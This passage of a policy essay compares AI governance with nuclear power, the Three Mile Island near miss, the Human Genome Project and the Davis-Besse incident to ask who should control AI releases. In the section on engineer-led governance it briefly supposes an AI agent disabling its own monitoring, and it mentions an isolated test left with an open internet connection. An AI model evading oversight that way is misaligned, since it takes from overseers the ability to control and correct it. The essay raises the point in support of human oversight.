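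Nuclear power is a more relevant precedent than nuclear weapons for deciding who should govern AI companies. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI developers with the operators of civilian reactors, because both offer something useful that could cause a rare disaster whose damage no company could pay for. They cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, which found that formally correct procedures hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They suggest offering AI companies a cap on liability in return for certified safety practices. That might encourage companies to take part, but like the American nuclear cap of 1957, it could leave the public with much of the remaining risk.

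### Learning from near misses

Reactor safety offers a more practical lesson. In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo urging it to warn operators against this mistake, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

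The 1977 event did too little damage to seem important, but it showed how the next accident could happen. Bhardwaj makes a similar point about AI, warning that incidents like the Australian Medicare breach could lead to something much worse, such as the shutdown of an electricity grid. One work in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Otherwise, the people a report would embarrass decide afterward whether the event matters.

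Learning from near misses may be harder with AI than with reactors. Two plants of the same design could share a fault for decades, but a company may replace a model within months, and its successor may fail differently. Lessons about the systems around a model should last longer. If one company leaves an internet connection open in a supposedly isolated test, others can check their own tests for the same mistake, whatever model they use.

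### The Human Genome Project as a model

Some people think comparing AI to nuclear weapons points policy in the wrong direction. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral calls the analogy counterproductive and recommends a model aimed at public benefit.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out nearly the whole sequence of human DNA. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of it, and laboratories in six countries did the work. From 1996 the main laboratories agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours, so that nobody could keep them private. The American programme set aside 3–5% of its budget to study ethical, legal and social questions. A private company, Celera, began a competing project in 1998, but the public project made sure everyone could use the basic data.

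The genome project is an attractive precedent for public research on AI safety and for paying critics from the start, but a less convincing one for building the most capable systems. Its public funders could insist on openness, and publishing a DNA sequence was much less dangerous than publishing the weights of a model that can break into computers. Companies also had a long lead in AI before anyone proposed a public project on this scale.

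The genome project's independence would be hard to recover in AI, as Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows. The lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The credits may be a good bargain, but they make a public laboratory dependent on two of the companies whose technology the government needs to judge.

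### Is engineer-led governance more necessary for AI, or less acceptable?

The best argument for leaving more to engineers is that nobody else can act in time. A company's staff can watch a model throughout its training, and Kierans and colleagues note that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods before release. If an agent begins to disable its monitoring, an engineer can stop it that day, while an official might not hear about it for weeks and might not know how to interpret the evidence. Biologists in the 1970s mostly published their methods, so outsiders could catch up. Far fewer people know how the leading AI models work, and most of those people are employed by a handful of companies.

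The best argument against applying the old cases to AI is that profit, secrecy and the scale of possible harm are more dangerous in combination. A company that stands to gain from a release has a reason to play down a warning. If it also keeps the evidence private, nobody outside can correct it, and the mistake could hurt millions of people. The old cases rarely combined all three. The Atomic Energy Commission kept secrets but had no shareholders, while chemical companies had to report their toxic emissions by law, so outside researchers could check their progress. Quartz reported that OpenAI declined to explain how it trained GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The safety reason can be genuine, since published details may help people build dangerous models, but the company can share those details privately with a government laboratory.

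Both arguments can be right, because they support different powers. Engineers' speed and inside knowledge are good reasons to let them stop a model without asking anyone. They are much weaker reasons to let a company decide alone that a model is safe to release, because a release can usually wait a few weeks for someone else to check it.

Opponents of such checks reply that a country could lose its lead through even a short delay. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) answers that these leads don't last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. This weakens the case for giving up safety checks to stay ahead. But it also means a country that delays a dangerous model on its own may gain only a few months to prepare before a similar one appears elsewhere.
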